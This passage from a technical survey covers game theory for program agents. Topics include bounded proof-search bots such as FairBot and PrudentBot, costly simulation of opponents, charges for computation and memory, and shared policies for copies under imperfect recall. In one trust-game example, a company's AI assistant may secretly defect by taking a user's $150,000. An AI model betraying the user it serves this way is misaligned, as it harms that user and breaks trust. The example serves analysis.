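When proof length is unlimited, an agent cannot be given a higher limit than its opponent. When PrudentBot plays DefectBot, it looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates, finds none, and defects. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that this search fails, because it would then prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and the search would succeed.

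For this reason, Barasz and colleagues have PrudentBot use PA+1 (Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that it is consistent) for its second test, which checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots pass each other's test. If they used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, they would not cooperate. A stronger system, such as PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable.

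Critch and colleagues asked for a version of PrudentBot with a budget, and Duclaux and colleagues supplied one that uses S and the same k for both tests. They worked out its moves against 14 programs for large k. If no certificate fits the budget, it defects against all 14, as DefectBot would. If the certificates fit, it cooperates with four of them, including bounded FairBot and itself. PrudentBot was designed to cooperate selectively, and whether the bounded version can do so therefore depends on the bounded consistency problem.

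Giving the second test a polynomially larger budget than the first could avoid this dependence, because the test could then prove that another such PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Adding the axiom that S is consistent would also work, as it does when there is no budget. Pudlák points out that a system with this axiom can prove Con(n) by substituting n into it, which takes a number of symbols proportional to log n.

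### Bounded FairBot against its mirror image

The result of the match between bounded FairBot and CUPOD does not depend on the bounded consistency problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout bounded FairBot's code gives CUPOD, which suggests that the two programs make opposite moves. Critch and colleagues conjectured that bounded FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates when k is large, but they warned that the symmetry argument was incomplete. The swap does not change the proof checker that both programs use. If the formal system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one move may not work for the other.

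Duclaux and colleagues designed S to remove this obstacle. S consists of Peano Arithmetic with one extra symbol for each move, and an axiom that one of these symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. They also chose the names of programs within S so that the swap turns each program's name into the name of its mirror image. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take any proof in S and swap the two symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic do not contain them, the extra axiom remains an axiom, and the rules of logic treat all symbols alike. The result is a valid proof of the same length.
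2. Bounded FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. CUPOD looks for a proof that bounded FairBot defects against it. The swap turns one statement into the other, so the two searches both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeed, bounded FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. But bounded FairBot would then have proved that CUPOD cooperates, which is false, so this case is impossible.
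4. Both searches therefore fail, so bounded FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

The result holds at every budget, whereas two bounded FairBots cooperate only if k is above some threshold. It also needs no certificate, because the argument is outside S and neither program has to find it. CUPOD cooperates because its search fails, and bounded FairBot can never prove this within its budget. The result applies to S, and a system without the same symmetry would need a new proof.

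Duclaux and colleagues also corrected one of Critch and colleagues' examples. The program DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but for large k it defects against every opponent. If DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true because its first part is false. A short enough proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and such a proof exists by Löb's theorem.

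### The Lean proofs and the open entries

The Lean formalization of these results contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, main statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so readers do not have to trust the agents. The results use only Lean's three standard axioms, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten new definitions, including definitions of proof length and of what a program plays. Readers still have to judge whether these definitions express what the researchers intended.

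When a match depends on whether a certificate fits, the Lean theorem gives the result both for when it fits and for when it doesn't. The 12 programs in the full table form 78 pairings, including each program against itself. The formalization determines the outcome of 69 and leaves nine conditional.

The main experiments use a smaller table of eight programs, with 64 entries. Four of these entries depend on the open question. They are bounded FairBot's pairings with DBot and EBot, each of which appears twice. DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. Bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with bounded FairBot. To prove this, bounded FairBot has to show that its own search fails when it plays DefectBot. EBot runs the same simulation first, which creates the same problem.

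Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that no certificate fits, so bounded FairBot defects in both matches. They repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption, under which both matches end in mutual cooperation. In simulations where higher-scoring programs become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation under the main assumption. Under the alternative, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

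The choice matters more when programs have only partial information about each other. Under the main assumption, full cooperation is possible at every level of precision above some threshold. Under the alternative, it is still possible when the information is very precise, but for more cautious programs it is also possible in some separate ranges of low precision and impossible between them.

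## When modelling another agent has a price

In the earlier program games, a program could run or analyse its opponent, up to some limit, without lowering its own payoff. If each simulation or step of computation does lower its payoff, an agent has to decide whether a prediction is worth making. The other agent can anticipate this decision, and may behave worse when it expects nobody to check.

### Buying a look at the other's move

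*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* illustrates this with a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect by taking all $150,000. Alice can trust the assistant, walk out, or pay c to simulate it first and trust it only if it is going to cooperate. The assistant can't tell whether she has simulated it. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

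| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks out and both get nothing. Now suppose a simulation costs $7,000. Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. She can't always trust it blindly either, because Bobble would then defect. Both therefore have to randomise, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

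- If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice gets 25 − 125d on average by trusting blindly and 25 − 25d − c by simulating. These are equal when d = c/100, which is 7%.
- Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. These are equal when she trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates 5/6 of the time.

Alice then expects $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000, so simulation helps both. The old outcome is still possible, because if Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice does best to walk out without simulating.

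A lower price makes Bobble defect less often, but Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, which doesn't depend on c. At a price of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time and Alice expects $23,750. Bobble still expects $25,000, so Alice gets the whole benefit of the lower price. If the price is above $20,000, she would rather walk out than simulate, and cooperation ends.

In any such game, if a player simulates only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what the simulation costs. Here a simulation has a 7% chance of saving Alice $100,000, so it is worth $7,000. The researchers also prove that cheap simulation can make both players better off in trust games where both would gain if the simulated player could publicly commit to a move in advance.

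### Finding out whether simulation helps

When simulation is cheap and the game's payoffs are generic, an algorithm can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of entries in the payoff table, which has 10,000 entries if each player has 100 moves. Generic payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences, as when every payoff is drawn at random. In these equilibria, each player randomizes over at most two options. The simulator mixes one ordinary move with simulation, and the simulated player mixes one main move with one deviation.

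Without generic payoffs, solving a simulation game can be as hard as solving any two-player game. For every game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the researchers construct a simulation game of similar size whose equilibria match those of the original. They also show that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game, so this problem probably has no polynomial-time solution. In some games with 20 moves per player, the equilibria change abruptly at no fewer than 2^20 (about a million) different prices.

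Cheap simulation doesn't always help. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can benefit only the simulator. In the following game, it can hurt the simulator, who is player 1:

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 does better with L whatever player 1 does, so player 1 answers with D and gets 2. Free simulation creates another equilibrium, in which player 2 chooses R because player 1 will see this and answer with U. Player 1 then gets only 1.

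Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people can earn 100 each from a joint project, after which player 2 locks the profits behind a four-letter password. If player 1 guesses the password, player 1 gets 200 and player 2 loses 10. If player 1 guesses wrong, player 1 goes to prison and loses 999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worthwhile, so the project goes ahead. But if player 1 can cheaply simulate player 2's choice of password, player 2 refuses to take part. A high price for simulation, which prevents cooperation in Alice's game, protects it here.

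### Simulating an agent that randomises

Alice's simulation revealed exactly what the assistant would do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) consider a simulation that reveals only the probability of each move. In their trust game, Bob submits a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob get 20 each (again in thousands of dollars). If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulating the robot costs 2.

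If Alice simulates a robot that cooperates with probability q, she trusts it as long as her average gain from doing so, 20q − 100(1 − q), is at least 0, so q must be at least 5/6. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than that. But at 5/6 Alice's average gain is zero, so she can't recover the price of the simulation. She stops simulating, and the only equilibrium is the original one in which she walks out. The paper also proves that this kind of simulation can't help both players in a broader class of games, where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

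Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose partial trust, which gives each player $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses only $25,000, which goes to Bob. She now prefers full trust to partial trust only if q, the probability that the robot cooperates, is at least 15/17, or about 88%. Bob gains a lot from full trust, so he usually submits a robot that cooperates with exactly that probability, and Alice gains $5,900 on average from trusting it fully. In equilibrium, Bob submits an always-defecting robot 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without checking. She expects about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

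Unpredictable randomness also solves the password problem, since player 2 can have a program generate the password at random. In general, it is still NP-hard to determine whether this kind of simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. Kovařík and colleagues note that the simulated player may be able to influence how difficult the simulation is. Bob could make his robot easier to analyse if he wants Alice's trust, or obscure its design if he plans to exploit her.

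### Programs that pay for their own complexity

A more general approach counts all of an agent's computation against its payoff, including the computation used to choose its own move. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player chooses a Turing machine, and payoffs depend on the machines' complexity as well as their moves. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or the use of random numbers. The machines don't read each other's code.

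Such charges can leave a game with no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Now suppose that a player is charged 1 for using a program that always plays the same move and 2 for using one that randomises.

1. Against any given opponent, some single move does at least as well on average as any random mixture. It also costs one point less, so neither player randomises in equilibrium.
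2. If neither player randomises, both always make the same move. At least one of them isn't winning, and that player can win by switching to the move that beats the other's.

So for every pair of programs, at least one player has a reason to switch. The same problem arises if only steps after the first 10,000 reduce a player's payoff. A program that tosses at most T coins can produce 2^T equally likely sequences, and no power of 2 is divisible by 3, so it can't give each move a probability of exactly 1/3.

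It can come extremely close, however. A program can toss two coins and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails, it tries again. It would have to give up and play rock after 10,000 tails in a row, but the chance of that is about 10^−3010. The players can therefore reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching programs. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if players are not penalised for randomising, they choose among finitely many deterministic machines and mixtures of them, and the game is computable.

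Players of rock-paper-scissors have nothing to gain by cooperating, so a penalty for randomizing neither helps nor harms cooperation. It just means that standard game theory can no longer predict what they will do.

### Payoffs that shrink with computing time

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), Fortnow considers programs that read each other's code and reduces their payoffs the longer they run. A program that takes t steps has its payoff multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1, and a program that never halts gets 0. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12, so a million steps reduce a payoff by one part in a million, and a trillion steps reduce it by 63%.

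With this price, a program can safely punish its opponent by simulating it. Each player submits a program that works roughly like this:

```
if the other program is the expected one: make the agreed move
otherwise: run the other program on our two source codes,
           then make the move that gives it the lowest payoff
```

If both players submit the expected programs, neither program runs the other. If player 2 submits a different program, player 1's program runs it and, if it halts, plays the harshest reply to its move. If player 2's program simulates player 1's in return, the two may run each other forever, like A and B, but player 2 then gets 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, player 2 gets at most 1 by switching programs, compared with almost 2 for cooperating.

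The penalty on computation time helps cooperation here because it gives players a reason to submit programs that halt, which replaces Tennenholtz's ban on loops. It also allows harsher punishments than in Tennenholtz's theorem. In a game where player 2 wins by choosing a different side of a coin from player 1, player 2 could normally win half the time by choosing at random. But Fortnow requires the programs themselves to be deterministic, so player 1's program can simulate player 2's and match its choice every time. Players can still choose at random which program to submit, and they can coordinate their moves by combining random strings stored in the two programs.

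If computing takes too long, discounting undermines cooperation instead. A player who defects at once gets about 1, so checking the other program and cooperating is worthwhile only if the payoff after t steps, 2δ^t, is above 1. With Fortnow's δ, that allows about 690 billion steps, far more than it takes to compare two texts.

Even a tiny discount for computation time can break an agreement that gives a player no more than an immediate move would. In one of Fortnow's examples, player 1 has a move that guarantees a payoff of 1. An agreement would also give player 1 an average of 1, but player 1's program would have to check player 2's program first, and the discount for that time brings the payoff slightly below 1. Player 1 therefore makes the safe move at once, and the agreement fails.

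The same computation may also reduce two players' payoffs by different amounts. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) note that a faster computer makes its owner more patient. Suppose each player's payoff halves every second, and the first player's computer performs a million steps per second while the second's performs a trillion. A million steps reduce the first player's payoff by half and the second's by less than a millionth. They apply this to a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Without discounting for time, Bob always wins. With discounting, if the two players' discount rates aren't too far apart, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins exactly when factoring is hard on average for some set of numbers that she can generate quickly. Because the players' interests conflict, discounting just moves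 the advantage from one to the other.

### The cost of finding a best response

Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which program is best for them, and their model doesn't count the computation needed to find it. Finding the best response to another program can take far more computation than running that program. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in repeated games between finite automata, which are simple machines with limited memory.

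Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines a finite automaton as having a fixed number of states and making a particular move in each. The other players' moves determine which state it enters next. The number of states measures the automaton's memory. Tit for tat needs two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects, and after each round it enters the state that matches the opponent's last move.

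A player who knows an opponent's automaton can track its state, so a plan only has to specify what to do in each state. With several opponents, a plan may need to cover every combination of their states, and six opponents with ten states each have a million combinations. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, shows that finding a best response takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is difficult otherwise.

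Uncertainty about a single opponent has a similar effect. If the opponent may be using any of r automata with m states each, a player may have to track the state each would be in, and there are up to m^r combinations of states. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that finding a best response then takes more than polynomial time in general, but only polynomial time if the number of possible automata is known in advance.

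Some players can't compute a best response to their opponent. According to Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but finding it may take a more powerful machine, such as a Turing machine, which can always do so. Chen and Tang model opponents as Turing machines with limited running time and find that computing the best response to a strategy is much harder than computing the strategy itself.

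This gives simple agents some protection from more capable ones. Suppose player 1 flips a coin n times and repeats that sequence forever, using an automaton with n states, while player 2 tries to predict each flip. Neyman describes a theorem by Ben-Porath that player 2 has almost no advantage in the long run if the size of its automaton grows more slowly than exponentially with n. With somewhat more than 2^n states, player 2 can eventually win nearly every round, but for n = 40 that is over a trillion states. Aaronson's Alice, discussed earlier, needed only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him because she could run his program, whereas player 2 has to work out from the moves which of a vast number of programs it is facing.

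### Memory limits and the last round

In a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, players with unlimited memory defect in every round in every equilibrium. This follows from the same backward reasoning that applies to agents that know the maximum number of simulated rounds. Neyman contrasts this result with experiments, in which people often cooperate.

A limit on memory can stop this reasoning, because defecting only in the last round requires counting the rounds. Suppose one player uses tit for tat in a game of 100 rounds with Howard's payoffs. The other player can gain only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the hundredth. Any earlier defection gains 1 point at first but then loses at least as much, even if the player also defects in the last round. Tit for tat cooperates in every round until the other player defects, so its moves don't reveal how many rounds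 have passed. The other automaton therefore needs 100 states of its own to count them. If both players' limits are between 2 and 99 states, both playing tit for tat is an equilibrium. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* lecture slides also describe this case.

Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is possible even when the automata are large enough to count the rounds. Yannakakis and Papadimitriou also found cooperative equilibria between automata of limited size in *On complexity as bounded rationality* (1994). *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a general condition for two-player games with n rounds. Both automata may have n or more states, but the limit on the number of states for at least one must grow more slowly than exponentially with n. Under this condition,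 as n increases, the equilibrium payoffs come to include nearly every pair of average payoffs that the players can jointly achieve and that gives each at least their minimax payoff.

Halpern and Pass explain that these equilibria require the players to begin with a short series of random moves and remember them afterwards, which takes up many of the players' states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the approach because cooperation depends on a pattern so complicated that following it uses all of a machine's computational power. A single misread move could disrupt the pattern, so any noise would make cooperation collapse.

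### Paying for each unit of memory

Halpern and Pass obtain cooperation more simply, by penalizing memory use instead of limiting it. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets −5. The payoff from round m is multiplied by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1. Tit for tat counts as using no memory, because each program receives the opponent's previous move as an input.

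Against tit for tat, defecting only in the last of N rounds gains 2δ^N, but the program needs memory to count the rounds, and a charge for that memory is subtracted from its payoff. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the gain is about 0.01, so any charge above that makes tit for tat an equilibrium. With ten rounds, the charge would have to exceed about 0.7. If only one player is charged for memory, that player still uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation on people by showing them how many rounds remain. If they then cooperate less, remembering the round number probably took them effort.

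Penalizing memory use can also destroy cooperation. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) considers a game that never ends, in which players care about their average payoff and prefer the automaton with fewer states only when payoffs are equal. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which has one state for cooperating and another for punishing. Neither ever defects, so neither ever enters the punishment state. Each player therefore prefers to delete that state, since doing so doesn't change the average payoff. But an automaton without a punishment state always cooperates, so the other player can exploit it.

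In Rubinstein's game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Rubinstein proves that no solution gives both players 2. At best, they can take turns defecting, for an average of 1 each. A solution can still include threats, but only if the states that carry them out are also used in normal play.

The charge has opposite effects in these two games because a player needs extra memory to defect at the end in Halpern and Pass's game, but to punish defection in Rubinstein's. Rubinstein's result also depends on the players choosing their automata without randomising. Hernández and Solan (2010) let them randomise, and prove that a folk theorem holds again as the charge for memory approaches zero.

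## Choosing one policy for many copies

An agent can use its own output to predict what an identical copy will do, and a similar shortcut works for any number of copies, even if they receive different inputs. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every input a copy might receive. If all the copies run one policy and share one goal, their designer can calculate the average result of each possible policy and pick the best. Each copy can also do this calculation itself, and they will all reach the same answer if they break ties in the same way. This avoids the regress because no copy has to model another's reasoning, but finding the best policy can still be a very hard optimisation problem.

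### A decision-maker that forgets

Suppose one instance of a program answers a customer in Paris, and another instance answers a customer in Tokyo a minute later without access to the first conversation. If the program counts as a single decision-maker, it knew something in Paris that it no longer knows in Tokyo. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives similar examples, including an agent that acts in the real world without knowing what it did in a simulation.

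The situations that a player can't tell apart form an information set, and a policy has to treat them all alike. A player can sometimes reach the same information set twice in one run of the game. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) named this absentmindedness in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. For copies, it means an instance can't tell whether another instance has already faced the same decision.

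### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver in a bar planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Two copies of a program could face the same two decisions, with the second copy starting only if the first continues.

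Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. To get home, the driver has to continue once and then exit, which no deterministic policy allows. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A coin toss gives 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. He then gets home 2/9 of the time, reaches the motel 4/9 of the time and takes the wrong exit 1/3 of the time.

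Randomising helps because it lets two instances act differently while following the same rule. Each needs its own random bits, because with the same bits they would act identically and average at most 1. If the instances received the messages "exit 1" and "exit 2", they wouldn't need to randomise, because a deterministic policy could get 4 every time.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only when there is absentmindedness, a result they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Without absentmindedness, each information set comes up at most once per run. The average payoff then changes linearly as a policy shifts probability from one action to another, so putting all of that probability on one of the two actions does at least as well as splitting it.

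### Whether an instance wants to leave the policy

The policy that seems best to the driver in the bar may no longer seem best to him on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and plans always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing only 1. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

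The same question arises for the plan with p = 2/3. Under this plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he believes with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Suppose he considers changing only the choice in front of him:

- Exiting gives 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing past the first exit brings him to the second, where his plan is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing past the second gives 1. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

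The two are equal, so he has no reason to leave the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but there is no paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can't control what he does at the other.

If the driver instead assumes that he will also use any new probability at the exit ahead, he wants to lower p from 2/3 to 1/3. He would then stick only to p = 4/9, which means exiting with probability 5/9 and is worth about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) responded to several such proposals in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, writing that they were still confused about the resolution and that the problem allowed several reasonable analyses.

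Later work on complexity uses two tests of whether an instance would stay with a policy. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the instance considers what would happen if it alone acted differently, as in the calculation that gave 1.6. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it treats its own choice as evidence that every instance with the same information chooses the same way. EDT needs a different rule for beliefs, which counts each possible trip once, however many exits it passes. Under this rule, the driver learns nothing about which trip he is on when he reaches an exit, so he maximises the same 4p − 3p² as he did in the bar.

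The best policy overall passes both tests. Any policy that passes the EDT test also passes the CDT test, but a policy can pass the CDT test and fail the EDT test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a driver with three chances to exit who earns 6 for exiting at the third and nothing otherwise. If the policy is always to exit, no instance can gain by continuing, because the next instance would still exit too early. The policy therefore passes the CDT test with a payoff of 0. It fails the EDT test because the driver would earn 8/9 on average if every instance continued with probability 2/3.

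Passing the EDT test doesn't make a policy good either. Suppose two instances with different inputs each choose left or right. They earn 100 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left, and 0 if they differ. The policy of choosing left on both inputs passes both tests, because an instance that switched alone would reduce the payoff to 0. Raising the payoff of 100 can make this policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

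### The complexity of finding each kind of policy

A player with perfect recall can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game by working backwards from the last decisions and choosing the best action for each history it might remember. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for several instances to share is NP-hard. Take 100 variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₃ is true, or x₈ is false, or x₂₀ is true". One condition is picked at random, and three instances each receive the name of one of its variables and answer true or false. They earn 1 if their answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. There are 2^100 deterministic policies, and a policy always earns 1 exactly when its answers satisfy every condition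 on the list. Finding such answers is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that Koller and Megiddo's proof also covers errors of any fixed size below 1/8, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. For example, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some policy always earns 1 from cases where no policy averages more than 0.88. Random answers already average 0.875 if each condition has three different variables.

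In general, the average payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, like 4p − 3p². Researchers can also turn any polynomial into a game of this kind, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the highest point of a polynomial with many variables. A gradient method, which repeatedly makes small changes that increase the payoff, may stop at a lower peak or at a flat point that isn't a peak. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the points where such a method can stop are exactly the policies that pass the CDT test.

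The table below lists the main results for a single decision-maker. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Task | Complexity | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decide exactly whether any policy reaches a given average payoff | ∃ℝ-complete | Questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
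| Decide the same up to a small error | NP-complete | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time |
| Find a policy that passes the EDT test, with a fixed limit on actions per input | PLS-complete | Searches that improve a solution in separate steps until no step helps |
| Find a policy that passes the CDT test | CLS-complete | Searches that improve a solution by small continuous changes, as gradient methods do |

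The last two results apply when the answer has to be extremely precise, for example correct to hundreds of decimal places. If an error of around 1% is acceptable, a gradient method takes only polynomial time to find a policy that passes the CDT test. With the same error, the EDT version can also be solved in polynomial time if each input allows only a few actions, but finding the best policy is still hard.

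*Imperfect-Recall Games* describes an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, even when there are many instances, if the total number of actions across all inputs has a fixed limit. For example, a policy for a highway with 1,000 identical exits needs only one probability. But the algorithm's running time includes a term whose exponent is the square of the total number of actions. The exponent is 4 for one input with two actions and 400 for ten such inputs.

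*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested several algorithms on 61 problems, including some about agents that can't tell whether they are in a simulated test. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. Gradient methods handled much larger ones, but regret matching was usually faster, often by orders of magnitude, and found policies that were at least as good.

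For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the current policy. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. If the driver starts with a 0.5 probability of continuing, the basic version changes it to 1, then 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66, which is already close to 2/3. Like gradient methods, regret matching is designed only to find a policy that passes the CDT test.

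### Teams that share a policy

A team of agents passes the CDT test if no member can gain by acting differently alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) examines when training a shared policy guarantees this. In one example, two identical self-driving taxis each choose between serving a group of people going home and a group going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If each independently chooses the work group with probability p, the team earns 1 + 2p(1 − p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at p = 1/2.

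A shared policy is locally best if the team can't improve it with a small change that all members make together. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no member can gain by changing alone, however large the change. For example, if one taxi tosses a coin, the team averages 1.5 whatever the other taxi does.

To see why, suppose that one of ten agents could improve the result by switching to action a. Now suppose that each of the ten independently switches to a with probability 0.001 and otherwise follows the old policy. Exactly one agent switches about 1% of the time, which helps on average. Two or more switch only about 0.0045% of the time, and if the probability of switching is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones. The small joint change therefore improves the result, so the old policy was not locally best.

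Once a developer has trained a shared policy to a local optimum, further training can improve the result only if it changes at least two agents.

Changes by several members at once can destabilise a shared policy. If one taxi drives to work with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the average rises to 1.52. As soon as one taxi slightly favours work, the other does best by always driving home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a locally best shared policy is stable against small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. In games with random payoffs, with two to five players and two to five actions each, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the game's size.

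Sharing a policy can also lower the best achievable payoff. The taxis would earn 2 if they could follow different policies. A similar version of the driver's problem has two agents, each equally likely to be the one who reaches the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that if one always exits and the other always continues, they average 2, compared with 4/3 for a shared policy.

But it may not be worthwhile for copies that share one policy to try to act differently. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they get this combination only 39% of the time. The best shared policy is for all to choose a, which is also stable because it is deterministic.

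### Finding and using a game's symmetries

The designer of a team of copies usually knows which agents are interchangeable, but in other games someone has to work this out. A symmetry of a game is a relabeling of its players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding symmetries is, in general, as hard as finding ways to relabel the points of a network that leave its connections unchanged. Finding them takes polynomial time if only the players can be relabeled and the actions keep their names.

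Shared names for actions can help copies coordinate. Suppose two players earn 12 each if they both choose yellow, both blue or both green, 10 each if they both choose red, and nothing if they choose different colours. If the players cannot tell yellow, blue and green apart, they can only choose among them at random, which earns an average of 4 each, so they should both choose red. Two copies that see the same colour names can earn 12 each, because their shared program can specify yellow.

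Tewolde and colleagues also studied how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium that treats interchangeable players and actions alike. When all players share the same payoff, the problem is CLS-complete, so gradient methods are generally the best available. When payoffs differ, it is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game.

Requiring symmetry can make a team's problem harder. Without that requirement, a team can find its best combination of actions by reading through the payoff table, which has only four entries for the two taxis. But for ten agents with three actions each, the table has 59,049 entries, while a shared policy needs just two probabilities, since the three sum to one.

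The problem can be easy when a game has many symmetries. If the symmetries leave only a fixed number of groups of interchangeable actions, finding a symmetric equilibrium takes polynomial time. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where all players and all moves are interchangeable, the only symmetric policy is to choose each move with equal probability, so there is nothing to calculate.

### Teams with opponents

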